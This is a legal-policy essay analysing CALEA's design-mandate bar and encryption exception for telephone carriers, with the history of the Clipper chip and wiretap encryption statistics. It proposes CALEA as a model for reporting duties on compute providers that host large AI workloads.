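# CALEA's limits on design mandates and decryption as a model for compute oversight

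## What CALEA requires of telephone carriers, and how its limits came about

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires telephone companies in the United States to build networks that can carry out a court-ordered wiretap. However, law enforcement may not dictate how a company designs its equipment, and a company need not decrypt a customer's communication unless it supplied the encryption and holds the means to undo it. A similar law could require companies that rent out computers for artificial intelligence to be able to report on the largest jobs they host. It would raise the questions of whether the government could choose the reporting method and what a company would have to do when a customer has encrypted the work.

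Compute providers own data centres full of processors, which they rent to customers, called tenants, who run their own software there. The computation a tenant runs is its workload. It may be a training run, in which a developer feeds a model large amounts of data and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well, or it may be the use of a finished model to answer users' queries.

Encryption is a mathematical process that turns readable information, or plaintext, into something close to random noise. Anyone with the right key, a very long number, can recover the plaintext quickly, while everyone else has to guess the key. According to Hurwitz (2017), in *EncryptionCongress mod (Apple + CALEA)*, a message that takes a computer one second to encrypt could take the same machine a million times the age of the universe to crack. Tenants can also use confidential computing, a hardware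 protection that hides data and code from the provider even while the processor is working on them.

### Why digital switching made wiretaps harder

For most of the telephone's history, a call travelled over a loop of wire running from one telephone, through a switch, to another. An officer could tap it with little more than a second pair of wires touching the first. The law on company assistance developed around that network. *Telecommunications Carrier Assistance to the Government* (1994), the House Judiciary Committee's report on the bill, describes a telephone company that refused to supply the FBI with leased lines for an authorised tap. A federal appeals court sided with the company in 1970, and two months later Congress let courts order companies to give all the technical assistance an interception needs. But no court had ever decided whether a company must also design its system so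 that a tap is possible. The question hardly came up until the 1980s, because the existing wires were already easy to tap.

Digital networks changed this in two ways. Carriers began turning voices into digital signals and mixing many calls on one line, so picking out a single call required special equipment. Hurwitz thinks this mattered less than the new ways of routing calls. Customers could forward calls, dial with short codes or redirect a call already in progress. The instructions for doing so travelled on a separate signalling channel that a tap on the customer's line did not pick up. A suspect could dial a harmless number, wait for the investigators to stop listening (the law obliges them to drop irrelevant calls), then redirect the call to an accomplice. Mobile telephones added to the problem because they switch between towers during a call.

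It is less certain how often this defeated a wiretap. In March 1994 FBI director Louis Freeh reported 91 incidents from an informal survey of police agencies, and in April the bureau raised the count to 183. The largest group, 54 cases, came from a shortage of ports for intercepts on cellular systems. In another 33 the agency could not capture dialled digits together with the sound, and 10 involved call forwarding. The FBI supplied the details on condition that Congress keep them private, so outsiders could not check them. But the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, had interviewed telephone companies and switch makers and found real obstacles with call forwarding, fibre and digital lines. And when Senator Patrick Leahy asked whether much of the ability to wiretap would soon be lost, the telephone industry's chief spokesman answered that this was "probably true" for new enhanced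 services.

### The four duties

Congress's answer stands in the U.S. Code's *Assistance capability requirements*, section 1002 of title 47. Subsection (a) requires a carrier to ensure that the equipment through which customers make, receive or direct calls is capable of four things:

1. Quickly isolating one subscriber's communications from everybody else's and letting the government intercept them as they happen, or later if the government accepts that.
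2. Quickly isolating call-identifying information, meaning the signalling data that shows where a communication came from and where it went, and letting the government have it in a form it can match to the communication.
3. Delivering both in a format that the government can send over its own lines to a place away from the carrier's premises.
4. Doing all this unobtrusively, with as little disturbance to the customer's service as possible, while protecting the privacy of communications outside the order and the secrecy of the tap itself.

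The second duty covers only information "reasonably available to the carrier", and the House Judiciary Committee explained that a carrier need not modify its system to make more available. Investigators also cannot use an order for dialling records alone to learn where a subscriber is, beyond what the telephone number reveals.

All four are capability duties, which require a company to build its system in advance so that it can assist the government when lawfully asked. Hurwitz considers CALEA arguably the first statute in which Congress put such a burden on private firms to help law enforcement. The duties are also performance standards, which set the required result and let the company choose how to achieve it.

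CALEA does not itself authorise wiretaps. The first three duties apply only "pursuant to a court order or other lawful authorization", and the fourth covers only authorised interceptions. Agencies get their power to wiretap chiefly from a 1968 crime statute, which lets courts approve wiretaps in investigations of specified serious offences, and a 1986 law that extended the scheme to electronic mail and mobile telephones. An agency cannot remotely switch on a tap inside a carrier's exchange, because an employee of the carrier has to activate it. Freeh testified that the bill would give law enforcement no more and no less access than it had in the past, and the House Judiciary Committee accordingly described the duties as "both a floor and a ceiling".

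### The drafts of 1991 and 1992

The government had first asked for much more. Section 2201 of *Senate Bill 266* (1991), a counter-terrorism bill proposed by then-Senator Joe Biden, declared that communications companies and equipment makers "shall ensure" that the government could obtain the "plain text contents" of communications when the law allowed it. The clause made no exception for communications that customers had encrypted themselves. But it stated only "the sense of Congress", which is a nonbinding opinion, and according to the explanation printed in the Congressional Record, it would not amend the wiretap laws. Hurwitz therefore overstates the clause when he describes it as a requirement to decrypt.

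The plaintext clause did not last long. *Senate Anti-Encryption Bill Withdrawn*, in a June 1991 newsletter from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reported that a new crime bill without the clause would replace the original. By then the clause had alarmed people who wrote encryption software. Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, count it among the pressures that sped up work on Pretty Good Privacy, Philip Zimmermann's free encryption program.

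The next attempt, a "digital telephony" bill that the FBI drafted in 1992, focused on access to networks. A coalition that included AT&T, IBM, Microsoft and the American Civil Liberties Union wrote an analysis opposing it, which Leahy (1992), in *Administration's Digital Telephony Proposal*, placed in the Senate record. According to the coalition, the draft covered every provider of electronic communication services and every owner of an office switchboard, which in practice meant nearly every business in the country. These providers and owners would have had three years to make their systems tappable or face a penalty of $10,000 a day. The Attorney General could grant exemptions, but the draft gave no criteria for them.

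The coalition's main legal objection was that existing law applied to communications networks as they were, whereas the FBI wanted a right to have them redesigned. It also warned that criminals could find and exploit the back doors, and that foreign customers would avoid American equipment known to contain them. It disputed the need for redesign, maintaining that no wiretap had yet failed because of the design of equipment rather than its capacity. The FBI's later list of 183 cases only partly rebuts this claim. Its largest category was a shortage of capacity, but the cases involving call forwarding and lost digits do look like design problems.

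Even critics of the 1992 draft were unsure whether it would have forced companies to decrypt. In its analysis, the coalition treated encryption at one point as a problem the draft did not address, and at another asked whether the duty to intercept, whatever features the target was using, would require a provider to defeat encryption it had sold. The FBI's wishes were clearer. Jarvis and Martin quote a classified 1992 report in which the bureau wanted encryption that police could undo in real time and a ban on any other kind. Leahy told the Senate that the government would like "trap doors" into all encryption technology that suspects might use, but he refused to make American businesses weaken their computer systems.

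### AT&T's telephone and the Clipper chip

During this debate, AT&T announced the TSD-3600, a device that fitted between a telephone and its handset. According to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), when two people with the device spoke, the units agreed on a new key for that call, then digitized and encrypted their voices. A wiretap could still have intercepted the call, but it would have yielded only noise.

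The National Security Agency, which handles the government's codes and code-breaking, hurriedly designed an alternative called the Clipper chip. AT&T agreed to rebuild the telephone around it, the government promised to buy a significant quantity, and the company recalled the original model. The government announced the chip in April 1993. It used key escrow, in which someone other than the user keeps a copy of the key. Every chip had its own permanent key, and two agencies each held half of the copy. At the start of a call, the chip sent out a short data field containing its serial number and the key for that call, with the call key encrypted under the chip's permanent key. Investigators with a warrant would record the field along with the call, read the serial number, get the two halves of the permanent key from the agencies and combine them. They could then decrypt the call key and use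 it to decrypt the conversation.

Clipper made it possible to legislate on network access separately from encryption. Freeh told a House subcommittee that access to networks was "distinct from encryption" and the more urgent of the two. According to Hurwitz, encryption was left out because technology companies and civil-liberties groups opposed any limit on it, and because the FBI expected the government's own purchases to make Clipper the common standard, which would take care of decryption without a statute. The bureau meant to return to Congress on encryption later. Under the remaining bill, a carrier had to hand over a target's call even if it could provide it only in encrypted form.

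The rest of the bill had changed direction too. The House Judiciary Committee called the final text "the exact opposite" of the original versions, which would have kept services off the market if nobody could tap them. Under the final text, a court can still order a company to comply, and can block a technology, but only if law enforcement has no other reasonable means of interception and the company could reasonably achieve compliance with available technology. If it could not, the company may sell the service without a means of interception. Congress also added the two limits in subsection (b), the bar on government-specified designs and the encryption exception.

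Clipper itself failed. In April 1994, six months before CALEA became law, Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, described a weakness in it. A receiving chip would decrypt a call only after it received a valid data field, but it checked validity with a checksum of only 16 bits. A caller could find a counterfeit field that passed by trying about 65,000 possibilities. The call would then be encrypted at full strength, and investigators could not use the counterfeit field to decrypt it. Hurwitz writes that flaws of this sort made the chip insecure, though Blaze's attack blocked the government's access to the call without compromising its secrecy.

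AT&T was the only company to make a full product with the system. In 1996 the White House tried a gentler version, "key recovery", in which private companies would hold the keys, but gave that up too about a year later. Jarvis and Martin approached 55 people and interviewed a little over a fifth of them, from both sides of the dispute. They concluded that the decisive factor was the software industry's argument that foreigners would not buy products with American escrow inside. One interviewee, the NSA's former general counsel Stewart Baker, remarked that nobody had examined that argument very closely. NIST, the government's standards institute, had published the formal standard, *Escrowed Encryption Standard*, in February 1994 and, according to its cover sheet, withdrew it as obsolete in October 2015, many years after the policy had ended.

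The encryption exception, by contrast, is still in force. The FBI gave up its demands in the belief that Clipper would do the same job, so it is hard to treat the exception simply as Congress's considered decision in favour of encryption. Hurwitz concludes that CALEA shows only that Congress was worried about encryption and did not know what to do about it. That may read too little into the text. The House Judiciary Committee wrote that the bill did not address Clipper, that it was not a precursor to a ban on encryption, and that it "protects the right to use encryption".

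### Why the Act does not reach compute providers

CALEA's duties fall on telecommunications carriers, and the Act exempts information services. The U.S. Congress' *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1994) defines an information service as the offering of a capability for "generating, acquiring, storing, transforming, processing" or otherwise handling information via telecommunications, and includes services that store customers' files. A company that rents out processors over a network closely fits this definition. It is also hard to see how such a company could count as a carrier, because that term covers businesses that transmit or switch communications for hire and those whose service the Federal Communications Commission finds is replacing a substantial part of local telephone service. A telephone company that also rented out processors would have these duties only for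 its telephone business, because the Act excludes carriers "insofar as" they provide information services.

Congress included the exemption in 1994 to keep the law narrow. The House Judiciary Committee had in mind email and online services such as Prodigy and America Online. It judged that earlier proposals, which covered every business and institution, were impractical and not justified by any law enforcement need. Exempt companies must still cooperate with wiretap orders, but they need not build anything in advance to make those orders easier to carry out. To the extent that wiretap law applies to compute providers at all, they are therefore in roughly the same position as telephone companies before 1994.

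A duty to report on AI workloads, and any limits on that duty, would require a new statute. CALEA can serve only as a model for it.

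## The bar on government-specified designs

The first of CALEA's two limits, section 1002(b)(1), is a single sentence directly after the four duties. In the U.S. Code, it begins "This subchapter does not authorize any law enforcement agency or officer" and then lists two powers: (A) requiring "any specific design of equipment, facilities, services, features, or system configurations", and (B) stopping a company from adopting any equipment, facility, service or feature.

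### What the sentence covers

The opening words of section 1002(b)(1) are weaker than a prohibition. Congress declined to give law enforcement a power over design, but if another statute let the FBI demand a particular design, the section would not by its own terms take that power away. Apple later argued in court that CALEA as a whole does restrain the government's other powers. The House Judiciary Committee described the clause more strongly, saying that law enforcement "may not dictate system design features", but the statute governs where the two differ.

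The sentence also applies only to law enforcement agencies and officers. It doesn't cover the courts, which have their own role under a later section, or Congress, which could pass another law. It also doesn't cover the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Section 1006, two sections after the U.S. Code's *Systems security and integrity* (1994), lets anyone petition the FCC if the industry's technical standards for wiretapping are missing or deficient. The FCC may then set "technical requirements or standards" itself. Its rules must meet the four duties by cost-effective methods, protect the privacy of communications outside the order, keep costs down for residential customers, encourage new technology and allow a reasonable time for compliance. Congress therefore let a government body write specifications, but withheld that power from the agencies that would use the taps.

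The bar protects a much wider group of companies than the carriers that bear CALEA's duties. It covers every provider of a wire or electronic communication service, every maker of telecommunications equipment, and the firms that supply carriers with products and software for internal signalling and switching. The House Judiciary Committee understood that there were over a hundred of these suppliers. An email company, for example, is protected even though it has no capability duty under CALEA. The bar adds little for such a company, because an agency could hardly base a power over its designs on duties that do not apply to it.

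Equipment makers have more to gain from the bar. Section 1005 requires them to supply carriers with the features the carriers need to comply, within a reasonable time and at a reasonable charge. Without the bar, the FBI might have argued that this duty entitled it to tell manufacturers of telephone switches directly what to build. Congress seems to have had hardware in mind. The version of the clause that the House Judiciary Committee approved covered only features, services and system configurations. The Act, which became law three weeks after the committee's report, added equipment and facilities to both paragraphs of the clause.

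Paragraph (A) would apply if an agency told a carrier to buy a particular switch, and paragraph (B) if the agency told the carrier to hold back voice dialling until investigators could tap it. Either paragraph would be easy to get around without the other. With only (A) in force, an agency could reject proposals until the company offered the design the agency wanted, and with only (B), it could prescribe a design that left out the unwelcome feature.

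### Results and methods

A design standard fixes the method, unlike the performance standards in the four duties. For call forwarding, one of the problems the FBI brought to Congress, a performance standard might read, "When a court approves a tap on a subscriber, the carrier must be able to deliver the subscriber's forwarded calls to the agency as they happen." A design standard might read, "The carrier must install a specified monitoring card in every local switch, and the card must copy each forwarded call onto a line leased by the agency."

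Under the performance standard, one carrier could copy a target's calls inside its switches, while another could route them through a central monitoring point. The House Judiciary Committee explained that not every component of a network has to be tappable, as long as the carrier can intercept each communication somewhere. In an order on CALEA, the FCC (2006) also allowed carriers to hire "trusted third parties" to process requests, conduct the surveillance and deliver the results. The carrier remains responsible for delivering the information on time and for protecting its subscribers' privacy.

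A carrier's choice of design can also change how much it has to deliver, so two companies offering the same feature could have quite different duties to the police. The first duty covers the communications a carrier carries. The House Judiciary Committee noted that which calls are in a carrier's control depends on the design of the service, "which this legislation does not purport to dictate". If a forwarded call reaches the subscriber's own carrier, that carrier must isolate it for the police. If the network sends the call directly to a different carrier, the subscriber's carrier need only make sure that the police can find out which company has it. In the final Act, this lesser duty applies only to mobile carriers.

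### When a detailed capability becomes a design

CALEA does not define "specific design", and a detailed enough list of required results can leave an engineer with very little to decide. Hurwitz calls CALEA "an exceptionally technical statute" that specifies detailed capabilities for switches. But its four duties are fairly general, and much of the detail came later, when the industry and the FBI argued over what the duties meant.

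In December 1997 two industry standards bodies published an interim standard, J-STD-025. A carrier that follows an accepted standard automatically counts as compliant with CALEA. The Justice Department and the FBI thought J-STD-025 left too much out and asked the FCC to add nine capabilities, which became known as the punch list. The FCC's *Third Report and Order* (1999) describes all nine. Some plainly described results, such as access to the content of a conference call that the target had set up, including the conversation of people on hold. Others came closer to describing equipment. The FBI wanted a "continuity check tone", an electronic signal that would alert investigators if the line delivering an intercepted call had failed. It also wanted one message confirming that a tap was still working and another reporting any change in the target's subscribed features.

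One way to test such a request is to count the practical ways to meet it. If the rule is that investigators must learn promptly of a failed tap, a carrier could comply in several ways, including having its staff telephone them, but if the rule is that the carrier must send a tone, there is roughly one way to comply. The FBI presented the continuity tone as a capability, but by this test it was close to a design.

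The test is harder to apply to the extraction of digits dialled after a call has connected. For example, someone might call a long-distance company's access number and then dial the number of the person they want to reach. Investigators wanted that second number, which is a result. But the digits travel as tones on the same channel as the voices, so the carrier would need tone-detection equipment to extract them. If only one kind of equipment can produce a result, a rule requiring the result also requires the equipment, however the agency words it.

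The parties also disagreed about where in the network taps should attach. Under the industry standard, a carrier sets up "intercept access points", where it can copy a target's calls or signalling. The standard treated call-identifying information as reasonably available, and so covered by the second duty, only if it was present at one of these points for the purpose of processing calls. The Justice Department and the FBI objected that carriers and manufacturers could put the points anywhere, even where useful information never passed. They proposed counting information as available if it was present in any part of the network that handled the subscriber's calls and the carrier could retrieve it without unreasonably affecting call processing. The wireless industry's association replied that a carrier that chose its access points to limit what the police received would not be following the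 standard, and that carriers did not have to redesign their networks to create information for investigators.

The FBI's proposal would have required carriers to do more, and probably to make some changes to their networks, but it did not prescribe a method. It was a demanding performance standard, which the design bar does not prohibit. A company that finds a required result too expensive has to rely on CALEA's reasonableness tests instead.

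The FCC sorted the punch list by asking whether subsection (a) required each capability, not by applying the design bar. It granted six items and refused three: the continuity tone, the message about the tap's status and the message about the target's features. It had earlier tentatively concluded that subsection (a) did not require these three, which are among the items that look most like designs.

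### Who may write the specification

In the federal appeals court in Washington, industry associations and privacy groups challenged four of the six new requirements. These covered digits dialled after connection, messages showing who had joined or left a conference call, signals from the target's use of features such as call waiting, and network signals such as busy tones. The court set all four aside and sent them back to the FCC in *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (Tatel, 2000).

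The main fault was that the FCC had not explained why the items counted as call-identifying information. Tatel considered this particularly serious because Congress had given the industry "the first crack" at developing standards and let the FCC change them only if it found them deficient. J-STD-025 defined the origin and destination of a call in terms of telephone numbers, and the FCC had gone well beyond these without identifying anything wrong with the definitions. Tatel wrote that allowing this would weaken "the major role Congress obviously expected industry to play".

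The FCC had also neglected two of the conditions on its power to write standards. It never explained how the new capabilities would protect privacy, although digits dialled after connection can include bank account and prescription numbers as well as telephone numbers. Nor did it explain why the cost was acceptable. Suppliers expected to earn $916 million from the original standard, and Tatel noted that the punch list, meaning all nine of the FBI's requests, would add more than 45 percent to that amount. According to the item-by-item estimates in the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006), the four items before the court would add $277 million, or about 30 percent.

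Tatel mentioned the design bar only as background and did not decide whether any of the four items was a specific design, so the case does not settle how to distinguish a capability from a design. It does settle that the FBI can ask for a specification but cannot impose one, that the industry writes the first version, and that the FCC can overrule the industry if it gives adequate reasons.

The FCC gave those reasons within two years. Its *Order on Remand* (2002) concluded that CALEA authorised all four capabilities and required carriers to provide them by the end of June 2002. The FBI thus obtained six of its nine requests from the regulator despite the design bar. The industry still did the technical drafting, and the standard's publishers had already issued a revised version in May 2000 to incorporate the FCC's changes.

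### When a court can order compliance

A carrier that falls short of its duties does not automatically have to change its service. Section 1007, the U.S. Code's *Enforcement orders* (1994), allows a court order only if there is no other reasonable means of interception, such as another carrier's facilities, and compliance is reasonably achievable. The second condition is also met if compliance "would have been reasonably achievable if timely action had been taken". The House Judiciary Committee explained that the first condition is meant to establish whether the agency is tapping at the most reasonable place, and that judgments about what is achievable must consider cost.

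Suppose a carrier launches a satellite telephone service in which calls between two customers travel from handset to satellite to handset without going through a switch on the ground. The carrier cannot isolate one customer's calls. It can launch without the FBI's approval and without an industry standard for tapping satellites, although the four duties still apply. If an agency later obtains a wiretap order against a customer and the carrier cannot carry it out, the court that approved the tap can consider an enforcement order, or the Attorney General can apply to a federal district court for one.

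If the suspect mostly calls ordinary telephones, the agency may be able to intercept the conversations through the carrier on the ground that connects them. The court would then have to refuse the order, even if the satellite company could easily comply. If the suspect calls only other satellite telephones, there may be no other way to intercept the calls, and the decision would then depend on whether the company could reasonably make its service tappable.

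A company can't refit satellites already in orbit, but the words about timely action stop it from benefiting from its own neglect. If a modest change before launch would have made the service tappable, the court can order compliance and set a deadline, taking into account the company's good faith and the effect on its ability to stay in business. It can also impose a fine of up to $10,000 a day. If the change would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars and made only a handful of taps possible, the court cannot issue the order, and the company can keep selling a telephone service that the police cannot tap. The House Judiciary Committee meant to excuse companies when the total cost is "wholly out of proportion" to the usefulness of compliance for that type of service.

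Section 1007 refers only to orders enforcing the Act and does not mention keeping a technology off the market. The statement that courts "may bar the introduction of technology" comes from the House Judiciary Committee's report. In practice, an order to comply would have that effect if the company could not modify the service or found that doing so was not worth the money.

The company could also have petitioned the FCC rather than wait for a court. The FCC has a year to decide whether compliance is reasonably achievable for equipment or services introduced after January 1, 1995. It must consider whether compliance would impose "significant difficulty or expense" on the carrier or its users. The statute lists ten factors, including national security, residential telephone rates, privacy, competition and the carrier's financial resources, and lets the FCC add others. The FCC's *Second Report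 and Order* (1999) gives guidance on these factors. If the FCC decides that compliance is not reasonably achievable, a court cannot order it unless the Attorney General has agreed to pay the costs, so the government has to decide whether the capability is worth paying for.

### The reasons for the bar and the FBI's complaint

The House Judiciary Committee wanted to preserve wiretapping without slowing an industry that had recently become competitive. When the Bell system held a near-monopoly, local telephone companies and the police could settle technical problems privately, case by case. By 1994 there were many more companies and services. A design chosen by one agency might suit some networks but not others, and would remain in force after the technology had changed.

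Carriers also argued that they knew their own systems best. In the proceedings after the court's decision, AT&T told the FCC that J-STD-025 combined the expertise of leading engineers from many companies, and that overriding it risked ignoring the industry "know-how" Congress had wanted to rely on. AT&T had an interest in a narrow standard, because carriers would pay for much of whatever the FCC added, but the engineering problem was real. In Next TV's *FCC Implements Wiretap-Aid Rules*, Matthew Flanigan, president of the manufacturers' association, explained that wiretap equipment had to work with hundreds of different network elements "while not crashing the telecommunications network".

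Another reason for the bar is that an agency with control over design might use that control to expand its surveillance. Dempsey (1997), in *CALEA Implementation*, accused the FBI of trying to do this. Dempsey had been a lawyer for the House subcommittee where CALEA originated, and by then worked for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group that later joined the court challenge. Dempsey told Congress that it had rejected early drafts of the legislation that would have given the Justice Department control over the design of the telephone system. According to Dempsey, the FBI was now using the standards process to get the same control, and had blocked an industry standard that did not include all of its proposals.

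The FBI complained that leaving the specification to industry produced wiretap capabilities that were late and incomplete. In its 1998 petition with the Justice Department, it argued that J-STD-025 would not give investigators all the communications and call-identifying information they were entitled to, or ensure that the information arrived in time. The record supports the complaint about lateness. Congress had given carriers until October 1998 to comply. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, the FCC first extended that deadline to June 2000 for all carriers, then granted many of them further extensions. The last punch-list items were not due until June 2002, more than seven and a half years after CALEA became law.

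It is harder to say how much of this delay came from the design bar. In 1998 AT&T's wireless business and the equipment makers Lucent and Ericsson asked for more time, partly because the standard was still unsettled and any change to it could force them to redo expensive engineering. The FBI was demanding such changes, and the FCC eventually agreed with most of them. The dispute over the standard therefore contributed to the delay, whichever side was more to blame.

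Congress did let law enforcement set one of CALEA's requirements, giving the Attorney General a year to announce how many simultaneous taps carriers must be able to handle. Dempsey testified that the FBI's first proposal, in October 1995, seemed to require enough capacity in major cities to monitor up to 1 percent of all customer lines at once. The FBI withdrew it after heavy criticism, and in October 1997, two years after the deadline, it still had not issued a final notice. Setting capacity was supposed to be easier than designing the technology, so it is doubtful that the FBI would have produced a full technical design any faster than the industry did.

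It is also unclear how much the delay hurt investigations. Dempsey pointed out that the number of wiretaps had stayed at record levels since 1994, even though carriers were still installing equipment designed without CALEA in mind. But a count of completed wiretaps leaves out those that investigators gave up on or never requested because they knew the carrier could not perform them.

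## The encryption exception and its two conditions

CALEA's second limit matters when a carrier has isolated a suspect's call that is encrypted. Under section 1002(b)(3), a carrier "shall not be responsible for decrypting, or ensuring the government's ability to decrypt" a communication that a subscriber or customer has encrypted. The carrier loses this protection only if it both supplied the encryption and "possesses the information necessary to decrypt" the communication. That information is usually a key.

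The exception covers both decrypting a particular call after a court has approved a tap and ensuring in advance that the government can decrypt calls, such as by storing a copy of every key in case an order arrives. If it had mentioned only decrypting, the FBI could have argued that a carrier's capability duties required it to collect keys it did not have.

### The four possible cases

A carrier has a duty to decrypt if and only if it meets both conditions.

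| Did the carrier provide the encryption? | Does it possess what is needed to decrypt? | Telephone example | Duty to decrypt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A carrier sells an encrypted calling service and keeps each call's key on its own server. | Yes |
| Yes | No | A carrier sells handsets that agree on a key between themselves, and it never receives a copy. | No |
| No | Yes | A customer buys a scrambler from another company and leaves a spare key with the carrier. | No |
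| No | No | Two customers attach their own scramblers to ordinary telephone lines and keep the keys to themselves. | No |

The word "and" limits the duty to decrypt to one of the four rows. If it were "or", three rows would create a duty, and a carrier that sold encrypted handsets would have to decrypt calls whose keys it had never held. It could comply only by redesigning the handsets or by no longer selling them.

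CALEA does not require the carrier with the spare key to decrypt the call, because the carrier did not supply the scrambler. Investigators might still get the key through some other legal power. The Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* (2025), a short briefing for members of Congress, summarises the rule as no duty to decrypt "unless the company already has the ability to do so". On that wording, the carrier would have to use the key.

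Most encrypted conversations today probably belong in the last row. In 2005 the FCC extended CALEA to companies that provide broadband internet access over their own facilities and to internet telephone services that connect with the ordinary telephone network, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption*. When someone sends a message through an app such as WhatsApp, the broadband carrier transports data that the app has already encrypted. The carrier did not provide the encryption and has no key. The app's maker did provide it, but messaging is an information service, so CALEA imposes no capability duties on the maker. The exception therefore only partly explains why a tap on a modern telephone may produce unreadable data.

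### Keys on the handset, keys on the network and deleted keys

Suppose a carrier sells end-to-end encryption, in which the callers' handsets encrypt and decrypt each call with a new key that they agree on and that never leaves them. The carrier has provided the encryption but does not possess the key, so it need not decrypt the call. The House Judiciary Committee expected such products and wrote that nothing in the exception would stop a carrier from offering encryption for which it "does not retain the ability to decrypt".

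The statute makes a carrier responsible for decryption only if it possesses the necessary information, and a carrier that would first have to write new software to get the key doesn't possess it yet. An agency might argue that being able to get the key is enough. A carrier that writes the handsets' software, for example, could send the suspect an altered version that copies every key to the police. The House Judiciary Committee's report gives this argument a little support, since it describes the duty as falling on a carrier that provided the encryption "and can decrypt it". But making the carrier write the software would come very close to making it ensure the government's ability to decrypt.

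The exception may not cover encryption that a carrier applies to its own network. Mobile networks encrypt the radio link between a telephone and the nearest tower so that nobody with a receiver can listen in. Customers don't ask for this encryption, and many don't know about it, so it doesn't fit easily within an exception limited to communications "encrypted by a subscriber or customer". If the exception does not apply, the carrier has its ordinary duty to let the government intercept the call. It could hardly claim to have met that duty by delivering encrypted radio signals that its own equipment decrypts every day.

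The two readings lead to the same result for the radio link. The carrier supplied the encryption and has the keys, so it would have to deliver a readable call even if the exception did apply. The readings lead to different results when a carrier's handsets encrypt calls end to end without the customer choosing it, and the carrier keeps no keys. The government could then argue that the carrier did the encrypting, so the exception does not apply and the lack of keys does not excuse the carrier from delivering a readable call.

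The carrier has the stronger argument. The exception treats encryption "provided by the carrier" as one kind of encryption by a subscriber, so a call cannot fall outside the exception merely because the carrier supplied the encryption. The House Judiciary Committee also described the rule without regard to who did the encrypting, saying that carriers have "no responsibility to decrypt encrypted communications" unless they provided the encryption and can undo it. A cautious carrier could still strengthen its position by having customers turn on the encryption themselves.

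Another carrier might have held a key and then deleted it. The word "possesses" is in the present tense, and a wiretap captures calls as they happen under an order the carrier already has, so the natural time to apply the test is during the call. A carrier that erases each key when the call ends must decrypt while a tap is running, but it cannot give the key to investigators who obtained an encrypted recording some other way and ask for the key a month later. CALEA does not require carriers to retain keys. A carrier that erased a key after receiving the order, to frustrate the tap, would be in a much weaker position, because it met both conditions when the order took effect.

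How the exception applies to divided keys is less certain. If a carrier keeps one half of a key and an independent company keeps the other, the carrier has some of the information it needs but cannot decrypt anything. "The information necessary to decrypt" most naturally means all of it, so the carrier would be exempt. But CALEA does not define possession, and a court might well decide that the carrier possessed the whole key if the other company were only a contractor that returned its half whenever the carrier asked.

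In all these cases, whether a carrier has a duty to decrypt depends largely on how it designs its own system. A carrier that does not want to decrypt for the police can choose a system in which it never holds the keys, and CALEA's bar on design mandates prevents agencies from using the statute to make it choose another. CALEA is stricter about interception itself, because a court can hold a carrier's past neglect against it. But a carrier that never collected keys has breached no duty, so the court has nothing to enforce.

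Hurwitz objects to reading the exception as a general licence, arguing that Congress meant only for CALEA to leave the technologies of 1994 alone, not to give "carte blanche to future technologies". Legislators may have intended that, but the exception contains no date and no list of technologies. The House Judiciary Committee's remark about carriers that do not retain the ability to decrypt also describes a choice that carriers would make in the future.

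### What the carrier must still hand over

The exception removes only the duty to decrypt. A carrier that cannot read a suspect's call must still isolate it and deliver it to the agency. According to the House Judiciary Committee, a carrier that intercepts a communication in digital form may hand it over in that form. The agency must then determine whether it is voice, fax or data and make it usable. Investigators can store an encrypted stream and read it later if they seize a handset that still holds the key or find a flaw in the encryption.

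The carrier must also supply call-identifying information. Hurwitz points out that most of section 1002 refers to communications and call-identifying information together, whereas the encryption exception refers only to communications. A carrier that encrypts the signalling inside its own network therefore cannot rely on the exception to justify delivering encrypted telephone numbers. Hurwitz attributes the omission to Congress having had little reason to expect that this information would be encrypted, since an exchange has to read the number a customer dials to connect the call.

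For an ordinary call between two encrypted handsets, the agency would learn which numbers were connected and when. This can be valuable evidence even if the conversation is unintelligible. But the duty extends only to information reasonably available to the carrier. If a suspect sends all internet traffic through an encrypted relay service, the broadband carrier can see only the relay's address and need not supply the final destination.

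### How often wiretaps meet encryption

Since 2000, Congress has required an annual count of wiretaps that encounter encryption, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. The office's latest report, *Wiretap Report 2025*, covers 1,735 authorised wiretaps. Investigators encountered encryption in 525 of them, or about 30 percent, and could not read the messages in 486 of those. State and federal results were similar, with messages unreadable in 217 of the 229 state wiretaps that encountered encryption and 269 of the 296 federal ones.

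For 2015, agencies reported encryption in only seven state wiretaps and six federal ones, out of more than 4,000. The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016) used these figures to argue that officials were exaggerating the problem. The number later rose to 472 of 2,101 wiretaps in 2023 and, by the Administrative Office's count, 608 of 2,297 in 2024. Agencies reported fewer cases in 2025, but the total number of wiretaps fell by 24 percent, so encryption affected a larger share of them.

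These counts probably leave out many investigations in which encryption mattered. When the 2015 figures appeared, an FBI spokesman said that agents could tell when they were likely to encounter encryption and "do not waste their time on fruitless endeavors" (The Washington Times, 2016). The FBI had an interest in explaining away a low number, but the courts' own reporting form supports the point. A note on the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Report of Application and/or Order Authorizing Interception of Communications* (2024) explains that when encryption blocks interception, "a wiretap would not be implemented or subsequently reported".

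The same form could also inflate the federal figure. Prosecutors must state whether they encountered encryption anywhere in the investigation, and are told to answer yes only if it affected the investigation's progress. A locked telephone seized during a search might therefore count, even if every call on the wiretap was unencrypted. If an investigation involved five wiretaps, one encrypted device could produce five positive answers. Another version of the form limits the question to encryption "in this Wiretap", so the answers don't all measure the same thing. Under the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Guidance for Completing Annual Prosecutor Summary of Wiretap Reports (Form WT-1)* (2015), prosecutors were to count encryption "of any kind", which makes comparisons over the decade even less exact.

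Another difficulty is that the Administrative Office had no data from prosecutors, who answer the encryption question, for 329 of the authorised wiretaps in the 2025 report. Excluding those cases raises the share that encountered encryption from 30 to about 37 percent. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026), a news release, notes that the totals also exclude wiretaps under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

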